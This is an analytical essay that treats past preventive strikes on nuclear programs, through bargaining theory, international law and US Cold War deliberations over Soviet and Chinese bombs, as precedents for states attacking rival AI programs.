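# Preventive strikes on rival weapons programs as precedents for AI

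## Preventive strikes and the terms needed to discuss them

In a preventive strike, a state attacks a rival to stop it from gaining a new capability. The best-documented targets are nuclear programs. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which one country attacked nuclear facilities or materials in another that had no bomb. He also describes other cases in which a government seriously considered an attack but held back. After he wrote this, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 and again in the war they began on February 28, 2026.

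A similar question now arises about whether a rich state, with a great deal to lose from a war, would try to wreck a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) program before it succeeded. Some strategists expect advanced AI to give whoever builds it first a large military and economic lead, and a government that believed this of a rival's program might make the attempt. The attacks on nuclear programs are the closest precedents, and interpreting them properly requires some specific terms.

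### Prevention, pre-emption and preventive war

Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in September 2007 is a clear case of a preventive strike: the reactor was not yet running, Syria had no bomb, and no Syrian attack was imminent. A pre-emptive strike, by contrast, is one that a state makes because it believes its rival is about to attack. The standard example is the Six-Day War of 1967, when Israel hit Egypt and then Syria to avert an assault it expected from its neighbors. In *Striking First*, a study for the American research organization RAND, Mueller, Castillo and colleagues (2006) call it arguably the only unambiguously pre-emptive war of the last century. They write that a state attacks pre-emptively to land the first blow and preventively to fight sooner rather than later.

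A preventive war is a full-scale war that a state starts because it expects the balance of power to shift against it. The wish to act before that happens is called the preventive motive. Theorists often trace it to a commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its future strength. In 1914, for example, German leaders thought a major European war was coming anyway and that industrialization would soon make Russia too powerful to defeat. Mueller and colleagues point out that these leaders had overestimated Russia's growth, which is a constant risk when states act on forecasts.

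Whether a preventive strike leads to a wider war depends partly on how the target responds. Syria did not retaliate when it was struck in 2007. In 2026 President Trump announced strikes on Iran's leaders and on its missile and nuclear programs, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (2026). Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases and at Israel the same day. Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) dates the first ceasefire to April 8 and reports that the fighting escalated again in July.

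Officials also blur the distinction between the terms. The US and British governments described the 2003 invasion of Iraq as "preemption", although Iraq was not poised to attack anyone. Some cases do have features of both. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the threat it feared was years away, as in prevention, but the chance to remove it would soon pass, which created the time pressure of pre-emption.

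### What the law allows

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another unless the Security Council authorizes it or they are acting in self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments take Article 51 to cover an attack that is about to happen. Britain's Attorney General told the House of Lords in 2004 that the law permits force against an imminent attack, but did not extend this to more remote threats. Australia and Israel took similar positions at the United Nations, according to Opinio Juris' *Why Preventive Self-Defense Violates the UN Charter* (2012). Other states, especially in the Global South, reject even the use of force against an imminent attack, as the jurist Marko Milanovic explained to Middle East Eye. Virtually no state accepts preventive self-defence, meaning force against more remote threats.

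A pre-emptive strike may be lawful, but a preventive strike without the Security Council's approval almost certainly is not. The distinction depends on whether the threatened attack is "imminent". O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, notes that states share no definition of the term, which makes the legality of particular operations practically impossible to assess. Some scholars would let a state act when it is about to lose its last chance to stop a threat, a rule that would fit the Osirak raid. That proposal had not won wide acceptance when Mueller and colleagues wrote.

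The 2026 war tested how much international law restrains governments. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) describes a broad consensus among international lawyers that the attack on Iran went beyond self-defence, because neither Israel nor the United States had suffered an armed attack or faced an imminent one. The State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) presents the attack as the latest round of an armed conflict already under way, fought partly in collective self-defence of Israel, rather than relying on prevention alone. Canada and Australia supported the operation within hours, and Germany's chancellor said that classifying it under international law would have "relatively little effect".

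The law still has some influence. Fuhrmann reports that India gave up the idea of bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because officials feared that "the international community would condemn us". Breaking the law seems to be one political risk among others, and a smaller one for a powerful state with sympathetic allies.

### What there is to bomb

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which means plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) calls obtaining it a necessary but technically challenging step. An attacker who can cut off the supply therefore does not need to find the workshop where the bomb would be assembled. The target depends on which material the rival has chosen.

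Plutonium comes from a reactor, where uranium-238, the common form of uranium, absorbs neutrons and turns by stages into plutonium-239. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, mixed with unused uranium and highly radioactive waste. To use it in a weapon, technicians have to take the fuel rods to a reprocessing plant, dissolve them in nitric acid and separate out the plutonium (Carnegie Endowment, *A Plutonium Primer*, 2004). This route therefore depends on two facilities, and the reactor is large, expensive and slow to build. It also gives an attacker a deadline, because bombing a reactor after it has started up risks scattering radioactive material.

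The uranium route needs no reactor. Natural uranium contains less than one percent of uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into centrifuges, machines that spin fast enough to separate the slightly heavier uranium-238 from the uranium-235. Each round raises the share of uranium-235 a little. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons* gives the usual thresholds: uranium below 20 percent uranium-235 is low-enriched and suits most power reactors, uranium at 20 percent or more is highly enriched, and weapons-grade begins at about 90 percent. Centrifuges are small, so a state can spread them over several sites or put them underground.

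Iraq's nuclear program in 1981 and Syria's in 2007 each had one main chokepoint, a reactor, and Israel needed to destroy only that. Fuhrmann judged the odds of setting Iran back by force to be substantially lower because its program was spread across several sites. He lists enrichment plants at Natanz and near Qom, a uranium conversion center at Isfahan, a heavy-water plant at Arak (heavy water lets some reactors run on unenriched uranium), a power station at Bushehr and a research reactor in Tehran.

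Both routes also have civilian uses. France supplied Osirak for peaceful purposes, under international inspection, and Bushehr was a power station still under construction when Iraq bombed it. In such cases the attacker acts on a prediction of how the owner would later use the plant.

An AI program is a loose collection of parts. The most visible is the data center, a building full of specialized chips and cooling equipment that uses as much electricity as a town or a city. People in the field call the chips and their processing capacity "compute." A few factories, known as foundries, make the most advanced chips, often in a different country from the one that uses them. Researchers train a model by having the chips adjust an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the system performs well. The owner can copy the weights like any other file, so a trained model can survive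 the loss of the data center that produced it.

Karl Mueller, lead author of *Striking First*, returned to the subject in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He lists possible targets, including laboratories, foundries, data centers, power plants and transmission lines, the models themselves, and people, from researchers to investors. He considers means ranging from long-range missiles to cyberattack, sabotage and assassination, nearly all of which have been used or considered against nuclear programs. An attacker could plausibly deny some of these, though hardly a missile strike on a data center.

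### AGI and prosperous states

Rivals would have most reason to fear a program close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines roughly as AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. Mueller also requires that the system can improve itself without human help, because enthusiasts' predictions of explosive growth and transformed militaries depend on that ability. A state might therefore build AI that meets the first definition without gaining the sudden lead that would make a rival consider bombing.

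There is also no agreed sign that an AI program is getting close. Nuclear programs have some physical markers, such as a reactor's start-up or uranium enriched to 90 percent. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* cites the lack of an equivalent for AI as one objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

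A prosperous state is one with high income per head for its time, or a large and growing economy. The United States in 1950 counts as prosperous because its incomes were high by the standards of 1950, however they compare with incomes today. Both leading AI powers, the United States and China, meet the definition now. China qualifies by the second criterion, since its economy is the world's second largest, although its income per head is well below the American level.

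Prosperity might make a state less willing to attack by giving it more to lose, but it also helps the state afford the aircraft it would need. Fuhrmann observes that Zambia may have felt threatened by the prospect of a South African bomb in the 1970s but would have struggled to destroy the nuclear plants on its own. Poor states can therefore be missing from the list of attackers simply because they lacked the means to attack.

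### The cases and the evidence

A considered strike is an attack that officials seriously studied or proposed but did not carry out. Including these matters, because a list of bombings alone would leave out every government that was tempted and refrained. The main cases are these, most of them from Fuhrmann's survey:

| Date | Attacker | Target | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | German heavy-water supply in occupied Norway | Struck, in wartime |
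| Late 1940s–1950s | United States | Soviet Union | Considered |
| Early 1960s | United States | China | Considered |
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel (Dimona) | Considered |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Considered |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa | Considered |
| 1980 | Iran | Iraq (Osirak) | Struck, in wartime |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq (Osirak) | Struck |
| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan (Kahuta) | Considered |
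| 1984 | Pakistan | India | Considered |
| From 1984 | Iraq | Iran (Bushehr) | Struck, in wartime |
| 1991 | United States | Iraq | Struck, in wartime |
| 1991–94 | South Korea, then United States | North Korea | Considered |
| 1993, 1998 | United States, with Britain in 1998 | Iraq | Struck |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria | Struck |
| 2025 | Israel and United States | Iran | Struck |
| 2026 | United States and Israel | Iran | Struck, opening a war |

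The wartime attacks are weaker precedents than the others. Iran and Iraq were already fighting when they bombed each other's reactors, so neither had to decide whether the reactor was worth starting a war over. Two strikes that were considered but never carried out fit the definition only loosely, because the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and China in 1964. Attacking the Soviet Union in the 1950s or China in 1969 would have been an attempt to stop an existing arsenal from growing. The American raids of June 21, 2025, which Just Security counts as the first direct United States attack on Iran's nuclear program, clearly fit the definition.

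Several kinds of evidence help interpret these cases. Theorists have worked out when a state that expects to decline should prefer to fight now. Archives hold the memoranda of officials who weighed strikes and decided against them. The aftermath of each raid gives some idea of how much it delayed the program. Political scientists have also used statistics to compare strikes, both those carried out and those only considered. There is less evidence for AI, and it consists largely of expert argument and simulated crises.

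All of this research suffers from the small number of cases. Fuhrmann found only a handful of bombings outside wars already in progress. Mueller and colleagues chose their twelve case studies for their relevance to American policy, and they warn readers not to calculate rates of attack or success from them. They add that no list can include covert attacks that stayed secret. Strikes that were considered but never carried out are even harder to count, because they come to light only when a government opens its files or a former official talks. Mueller and colleagues left out the American deliberations over North Korea in 1994 partly because the records were classified.

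Judging each case also requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The Osirak raid destroyed the reactor, but whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor intact, and Fuhrmann notes that scholars still dispute the raid's effectiveness. For strikes that never happened, we have to estimate what an attack would have caused. Fuhrmann thinks an Indian attack on Kahuta could well have led to war with Pakistan, which would make India's restraint look wise, though no one can check. Restraint by a rich state is also hard to interpret because several explanations fit the same decision. American officials who declined to bomb China's program may have feared what their country could lose, or may have doubted that the bombing would work.

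## Why a state might attack before a rival grows stronger

Fear of losses and doubt about success would each have kept the United States from bombing China. To tell such explanations apart, we first need a theory of when an attack would have made sense. Political scientists have one that treats war as a failure to reach a bargain.

### War as a failed bargain

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that war wastes resources. Whatever settlement two states reach after fighting, both would have done better to agree to it beforehand. Suppose two players are dividing $100. If either chooses to fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each player, and any split that gives each at least $31 is better for both. A government's belief that it would gain from a war is not enough to explain the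 war, because there should still be a deal it prefers. An explanation must also identify what stops the two sides from reaching that deal.

Fearon finds two main obstacles to a peaceful bargain. One is private information. Each government knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to bluff. If both players feel sure of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. The other is the commitment problem, which Fearon sees as the source of preventive war.

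A rising state does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it would gladly offer generous terms now and promise to keep to them. Once it is strong, though, it can demand more, and its rival will have to give way. Both governments can foresee this, and no higher authority can enforce the promise, so the rival has little reason to rely on it. This problem can arise even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other.

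In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. He gives the example of Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained considerable leverage over the United States because the country relied on oil. Austria and Germany had a similar fear about Russian policy in the Balkans in 1914. Russia could have promised restraint, but Fearon thinks such a deal was "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing."

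A rising state can sometimes limit the source of its new strength or hand part of it over, and it may want to if this averts an attack. European powers once did something like this when a state that had gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains. A state with a nuclear program can surrender fissile material and admit inspectors, which rivals can check more easily than a promise of good behavior.

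*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that the same mechanism operates in pre-emptive attacks and in disputes over strategic territory. In each case, bargaining breaks down when power shifts within a single period by more than the two states would save by staying at peace. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size, because the two states can adjust their terms gradually if the same shift takes many years.

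### The condition for attack

Fearon's model reduces to one inequality. Seen from the declining state's side, attack pays if

p1 − c > (1 − d) + d(p2 − c)

Here p1 is the declining state's chance of winning a war now, and p2 is its chance after the rival has grown stronger. The cost of war, c, is a share of the stakes the two states divide each year. The weight on the future, d, is the value of next year's stakes relative to this year's.

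The left side is the value of attacking. The winner takes all the stakes from then on, so the declining state can expect a share of p1 a year, less the cost. The right side is the most the declining state can get by waiting. This year the rival is still weak and can concede everything, a share of 1. From next year the rival is strong and offers only what the declining state could get by fighting, p2 − c. The weights 1 − d and d are the proportions of the total value that fall in the first year and in all later years.

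Suppose, as an invented example, that the declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning now, so p1 = 0.6, with c = 0.1 and d = 0.9. A cost of 0.1 a year then equals a one-time loss of one full year's stakes. Attacking is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.50. If the chance of winning will fall to 50 percent, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, so the state attacks. If the chance will fall only to 55 percent, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505, so the state waits.

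With these figures, the state switches from waiting to attacking when p2 drops below about 0.544, so a very small difference in the forecast can change the decision. No intelligence service could estimate the odds of a future war that precisely.

If the shift in power is two years away, the state can have another year of peace and attack just before it loses its advantage. Waiting is better than attacking at once if the year of peace is worth more than 0.50 to the state. A government can therefore have a strong preventive motive and still do nothing for years.

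### Which costs restrain an attacker

In this model, a more destructive war is only a weak deterrent, because the cost appears on both sides of the inequality. In the table, only the costs change, while p1 stays at 0.6, p2 at 0.5 and d at 0.9.

| Costs | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War costs 0.1 whenever it comes | 0.50 | 0.46 | Attack |
| War costs 0.2 whenever it comes | 0.40 | 0.37 | Attack |
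| War costs 0.4 whenever it comes | 0.20 | 0.19 | Attack |
| War costs 0.1, plus 0.05 for striking now | 0.45 | 0.46 | Wait |

Even a fourfold rise in the general losses from war leaves the decision unchanged, while an extra loss of 0.05 that applies only to striking now reverses it. A state that would suffer badly in any war is also easy to coerce later, because its stronger rival knows how much it would concede to avoid fighting and raises its demands by that amount. Higher expected losses from war therefore make both waiting and attacking worse.

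An added disadvantage of striking now has no such effect on the later bargain. Allies might desert a state that starts a war but support one that has to defend itself. The attacker's forces might be unready this year, or it might depend on trade with the rival that it could later replace. Governments sometimes try to avoid the political disadvantage. Levy (2011) observes in *Preventive War* that German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted that Russia mobilize first so that Russia would take the blame.

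The result depends on the assumption that the rival, once strong, will make the offers and keep everything the two states save by not fighting. If the two states have equal costs and share the savings equally, the declining state gets 0.5 a year after the shift instead of 0.4. Waiting is then worth 0.55, so the declining state does not attack.

In Powell's model, war's destructiveness strongly discourages attack because the declining state makes the offers and so keeps everything saved by avoiding war. If states care about the future almost as much as the present, attacking is worthwhile only when the gain from fighting now rather than later exceeds the losses from war. If war destroys 10 percent of what is at stake, the declining state's chance of winning must be set to fall by more than 11 percentage points for attack to be worthwhile. If war destroys 20 percent, the expected fall must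 be more than 25 points.

A prosperous state has more to lose in a war, which is a good reason not to start one under Powell's assumption. Under Fearon's, its wealth mostly gives a stronger rival something to extort. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how well the state expects to bargain after it has lost its lead, and its present income is weak evidence of that.

Powell describes a second route to war that requires no shift in power. A state may find that deterring its rival forever is more expensive than trying to eliminate it. For very patient states, a war that destroys a tenth of the two sides' combined resources is cheaper than peace if their armaments use up more than a tenth every year. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of indefinitely maintaining a lead over the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or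 into some form of dictatorship. On this reasoning, a rich state has less reason to attack because it can more easily afford to keep deterring its rival.

### Strikes that only delay

In these models, a war settles the matter permanently. Most strikes on nuclear facilities have aimed only to destroy a plant that the owner could rebuild. Levy writes that a government considering such a strike has to estimate the target's likely response, the damage the strike would do, and the time the target would need to recover. If the target could recover within a few years, he writes, the benefit may be too temporary to justify the risk.

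A strike can also change how badly the target wants a bomb. In another invented case, a rival has a 40 percent chance of having a bomb from year 5 if no one attacks. A strike would delay the earliest date to year 10, but it would also convince the rival's leaders that they need a bomb, raising the chance to 80 percent. One way to compare these outcomes is to count how many of the next 20 years the attacker can expect to face an armed rival.

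- Without a strike, the figure is 0.4 × 15 = 6 years.
- With a strike that raises the chance to 80 percent, it is 0.8 × 10 = 8 years.
- With a strike that raises the chance only to 50 percent, it is 0.5 × 10 = 5 years.

Both strikes cause the same five-year delay, but the first backfires and the second helps. The break-even point is a 60 percent chance. The length of the delay is therefore not enough to judge a raid. Some evidence suggests that the Osirak raid made Iraq try harder to build nuclear weapons.

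The comparison also depends on how many years are counted. After ten years, the strike that eventually backfires looks like a complete success, because the rival has no bomb. Without the strike, the attacker could have expected the rival to be armed for two of those years. The expected totals are equal at year 15, and the strike is worse only after that. Giving less weight to distant years also favors striking. With the weight of 0.9 a year from the earlier example, the 20-year totals are almost equal, at 1.88 without the strike and 1.82 with it.

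A leader who looks only a few years ahead may overestimate the value of a strike. Levy points out that short horizons can also discourage a strike, especially in democracies. An elected leader suffers the political damage from a war that starts now, but can leave the consequences of inaction to a successor.

The political scientist Scott Silverstone says in Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019) that in the vast majority of historical cases of preventive war, the attacker created the danger it was trying to avoid, by causing hostility and a desire for revenge. This could plausibly make a state more likely to build a bomb after a strike. But it is hard to confirm how often this happens, because each case requires judging what would have happened without the attack.

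### Hidden programs and uncertain intelligence

So far, each state has known what the other is doing. Real governments have to guess, and their guesses matter most when the rival is trying to build something in secret.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that governments choose to make, rather than from economic growth. A government can therefore decide against an investment that would provoke an attack. If its rival could see everything it did, the government would expect to be attacked as soon as it started investing, so it would not start. The threat of preventive war would then keep the peace without anyone carrying it out. This works only if the shift in power is large enough to make an attack worthwhile. A government could modestly improve its forces in the open, because preventing that would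 not justify a war.

The threat of attack deters a government less if it thinks it can hide a weapons program, because it may try to finish before anyone finds out. Knowing this, its rival may attack without conclusive evidence. Suppose an attack would certainly stop a program but do the attacker 10 units of harm, while a completed program would do it 100. Attacking is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the program exists is above 10 percent. If the completed program would do only 20 units of harm, the chance has to be above 50 percent. The more a government fears a new weapon, the less evidence it needs to attack, and the more often it will attack a country that has no program.

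In a reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, David Lake identifies delay as this model's main innovation. Military investments take time to improve a state's chances in war, so a rival can attack before they do. Debs and Monteiro used the theory to explain the American invasion of Iraq in *What Caused the Iraq War* (2013). The case fits the theory's treatment of weak evidence well. American leaders justified the war largely by the danger of an Iraqi nuclear bomb, but inspectors found no active nuclear weapons program after the invasion.

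*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a contest in which one state invests in a nuclear program and the other gets imperfect information about its progress. Unless the two make a deal, the observer waits until a bomb seems imminent before attacking. If it waits too long and the rival gets a bomb, the rival gets better terms and Bas and Coe expect no war.

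Luck plays a large part in the outcome. A rival's program may advance suddenly, or the observing state may learn of an advance only after the rival has a bomb. The observing state may also overestimate the program and start a war by mistake. Bas and Coe find that, historically, a program's progress and the intelligence estimates of it explain most of what happened between states seeking a bomb and their potential attackers. A long period of restraint may therefore mean only that officials thought the bomb was still some way off. It would be wrong to credit prosperity or the law for that restraint without first checking what intelligence services reported at the time.

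Bas and Coe also find that slowing a rival's program or monitoring it more closely may encourage proliferation. One likely reason is that a state with good intelligence on the program can tolerate its early stages, which makes it safer for the rival to start. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* concludes that governments should judge sabotage and improved surveillance by their likely effect on each potential proliferator, since a measure that discourages one may encourage another.

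### Misjudgment, and the shifts that passed in peace

One objection to the whole approach is that leaders misjudge how power is shifting. *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, an earlier article by Levy, defines the preventive motive in terms of what leaders perceive. Levy thinks they often judge how far a rival will grow by how fast it is growing, which can easily mislead them about a country in the middle of a growth spurt. Leaders also focus on different parts of a rival's power. In the mid-1930s, French leaders worried most about the German army, while the British worried about German air power.

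Mistakes can lead to restraint as well as to war. British leaders in the 1930s expected Germany's gains to be temporary, and Levy considers this belief critical to their appeasement policy. Many people have since argued that Britain and France should have fought in 1936, when Germany was weaker, instead of in 1939.

Levy also cites psychological research suggesting that people take greater risks when they expect to lose something they already have. A government in decline may therefore gamble on a war that it would reject if it weighed the odds calmly, as Japan did when it attacked the United States in 1941. Bismarck warned against preventive war, which he likened to "suicide for fear of death."

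Leaders' interests may also differ from their country's. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for the state as a whole if winning would help it stay in office.

The second objection is that most power shifts do not lead to war. The United States overtook Britain at the end of the nineteenth century without a war, and it later let both the Soviet Union and China acquire nuclear weapons. Levy cannot think of a war that the preventive motive alone was sufficient to cause. He prefers to treat prevention as a strategy, or as one cause among several, rather than as a type of war. Fearon similarly concludes that fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914 but did not cause the war on its own, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

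The bargaining account allows for power to shift without war. Some shifts are too slow to make war worthwhile, and others leave the declining state with better options, such as finding allies or rearming. Levy expects the preventive motive to be weaker when the declining state does not think its rival will exploit its new strength. He also expects it to be weaker when there are several great powers, because the declining state can find allies more easily and has to worry that a war would leave it exposed to a third country. The motive is stronger when the rival is about to cross a military threshold, and his clearest example is acquiring nuclear weapons.

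This flexibility also makes the theory hard to test. No one can observe p2, c or d directly, so a historian can explain almost any attack by saying that the expected shift was large and almost any restraint by saying that it was small. Testing the theory requires independent evidence of what officials believed at the time, such as their estimates of the rival's progress and of their own losses. Applying it to AI requires the same kind of evidence. Fearon addressed AGI in a 2025 paper. Burdette and Demelash apply preventive-war theory to AGI and judge the probability of war low in absolute terms.

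## American deliberations about striking the Soviet and Chinese programs

Government files are the best independent evidence of what officials believed, and the United States has opened many of its own. For about a decade after 1945, Americans in and around the government argued over whether to attack the Soviet Union while it was still weak. Between 1961 and 1964, officials looked for ways to stop China from getting a bomb. No president ordered an attack in either case.

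### The Soviet Union during the American monopoly

General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, argued for preventive action in a memorandum of January 1946. He wrote that a realistic United States would not let any country that was not a firm ally make atomic weapons. If such a country tried, he wrote, the United States would destroy its capacity to make them before it became a threat.

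Few officials were so blunt. The military historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because it went against an American ideal of never striking the first blow. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), a leading study of the period, Marc Trachtenberg found that serious people inside and outside the government favored the idea, most of all in the air force, and that it stayed alive until about 1954. By contrast, History News Network's *The Immorality of Preventive War* describes the idea's Cold War advocates as people dismissed as "a crowd of loonies," perhaps because leaders had been so reticent.

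For most of the monopoly, however, the United States had little to attack with. The American figures below come from declassified government records, and the Soviet figures are outside estimates.

| End of year | American nuclear weapons | Soviet nuclear weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
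| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |

In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, set up a committee to judge what an atomic air offensive would achieve. According to the historian David Holloway, the committee concluded in May 1949 that even atomic bombs on seventy cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Planners wrote that assumption into their emergency war plan, Offtackle. The committee expected the bombing to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent and kill as many as 2.7 million people, but also to rally the population behind the government. Soviet armies could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. In the terms of Fearon's model, the United States was much less likely to win a war with acceptable losses than its atomic monopoly would suggest.

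A smaller attack, aimed only at the nuclear program as Groves had proposed, required knowing where the program was and how far it had progressed. American intelligence knew little about either. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949, and Washington learned of the test from radioactive debris that an aircraft collected several days later. Bas and Coe's model allows for this kind of late discovery.

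### The debate of 1950

After the Soviet test, the question became whether to go to war against a country that had a few bombs and could make more. President Truman ordered a review of strategy, and in April 1950 he received the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. Paul Nitze of the State Department led the drafting. The paper compared four courses of action: continuing as before, withdrawing into isolation, going to war, and rapidly building up Western strength.

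Some supporters of war argued that the Western countries would probably never mobilize fully without one, and Nitze's group conceded that this was "a powerful argument in the light of history." The group still rejected war, first on military grounds. It judged that the United States could mount only one kind of major offensive, an atomic one, and that this alone would not make the Soviet leadership give in. Soviet forces could still take most or all of Europe and Asia, and Western Europe's free institutions would not survive the long struggle that followed.

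NSC-68 also objected to a surprise attack on moral grounds. It predicted that Americans would probably support the war once it began, but that responsibility for starting it would be "morally corrosive." Many people at home, and more in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just. That would make it harder to build a stable international order afterwards, so even a victory would settle little. NSC-68 therefore rejected preventive war but allowed pre-emption, meaning a strike against an attack that was already on its way or about to be delivered.

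The National Security Council concluded that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to deliver a heavy surprise atomic attack. It recommended rearming and thought the country could afford to. It put American national product in 1949 at $255 billion, against about $65 billion for the Soviet Union, and only 6 percent of the American total went to the military. This unused capacity gave the United States an alternative to war that a poorer country would have lacked.

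The Korean War, which began in June 1950, made the argument public. On August 25, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to do anything for peace, even start a war to compel cooperation. The State Department promptly disowned the speech, though Truman kept Matthews in his post until the following summer. A week after the speech, the air force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of its Air War College. Anderson had told a reporter that he could break up Russia's five atomic bomb "nests" in a week if ordered to.

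These episodes mainly show what an official could safely say in public, since Anderson had made the same case to officers at the college without losing his job.

### Eisenhower's doubts

American officials thought of their nuclear lead as an asset that would waste away as the Soviet stockpile grew, and Trachtenberg takes his title from this idea. In his account, the belief shaped policy even though nobody ordered a preventive war. During the winter of 1950–51, Truman's advisers avoided widening the Korean War partly because the United States was unready for a general war with the Soviet Union. By 1953 the military build-up was well advanced, and American leaders were more willing to risk escalation. In Fearon's model, a drawback that applies only to striking now, such as an unready army, can be enough to make a state wait.

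In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device. The following month, Eisenhower worried in a letter that the cost of staying ahead might drive the United States to war. He added that the country might have to ask whether its duty to future generations required it to begin the war "at the most propitious moment." In the spring of 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested considering a deliberate war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a real menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this was contrary to the nation's founding principles.

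Eisenhower sided with Ridgway, partly because he could not see what the United States would gain by winning. In June 1954 he asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a wrecked and starving territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok. At a press conference in August he said he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war. The basic policy paper his advisers completed in December rejected both preventive war and acts intended to provoke war. By then the American nuclear stockpile was more than ten times its size at the end of 1949, but the Soviet Union had enough weapons to do terrible damage to Western Europe in return.

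### Kennedy and the Chinese bomb

In 1961 China had no nuclear weapons, its program depended on a few large plants, and the Soviet Union had stopped helping it. Mao Zedong had authorized the program in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. The next year he told the Communist Party's Politburo, "If we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing" (Burr 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*).

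The prospect of a nuclear-armed China alarmed President Kennedy. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) is the fullest account of how he and his successor responded. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that the president considered a nuclear China "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act unless the Chinese agreed to stop. That month Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of a treaty banning nuclear tests was to halt or delay the Chinese program. Yet nobody in his government had produced a comprehensive analysis of what a nuclear China would do. In a 1961 report, the Joint Chiefs had predicted a "marked impact" on American security but did not specify what it would be.

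In February 1963 Nitze, by then at the Pentagon, asked the Joint Chiefs how the United States might persuade or force China to accept a test ban. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, signed the reply on April 29. The attached study covered options ranging from propaganda and diplomacy to sabotage, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air attacks on nuclear plants and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon.

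LeMay was a famous advocate of bombing, but in his covering memo he called it "unrealistic to use overt military force." China might sign a treaty under pressure and then break it. An American attack could bring retaliation and escalation, and would be hard to justify to the world. He thought Soviet cooperation would improve the odds considerably and might be "the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence."

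Much therefore depended on the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. China and the Soviet Union were quarreling openly, and Kennedy's advisers hoped to take advantage of this. A Pentagon official, Arthur Barber, drafted a plan that began with political persuasion, led by Moscow, and ended with joint air strikes. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up a planned NATO nuclear force that Moscow disliked, until Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that America's allies were too deeply involved. At a meeting on June 21, 1963, the head of the arms control agency, William Foster, raised the idea of an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) presumes that he meant a bombing staged to look like a mistake, and questions how either country could have managed one so deep inside China.

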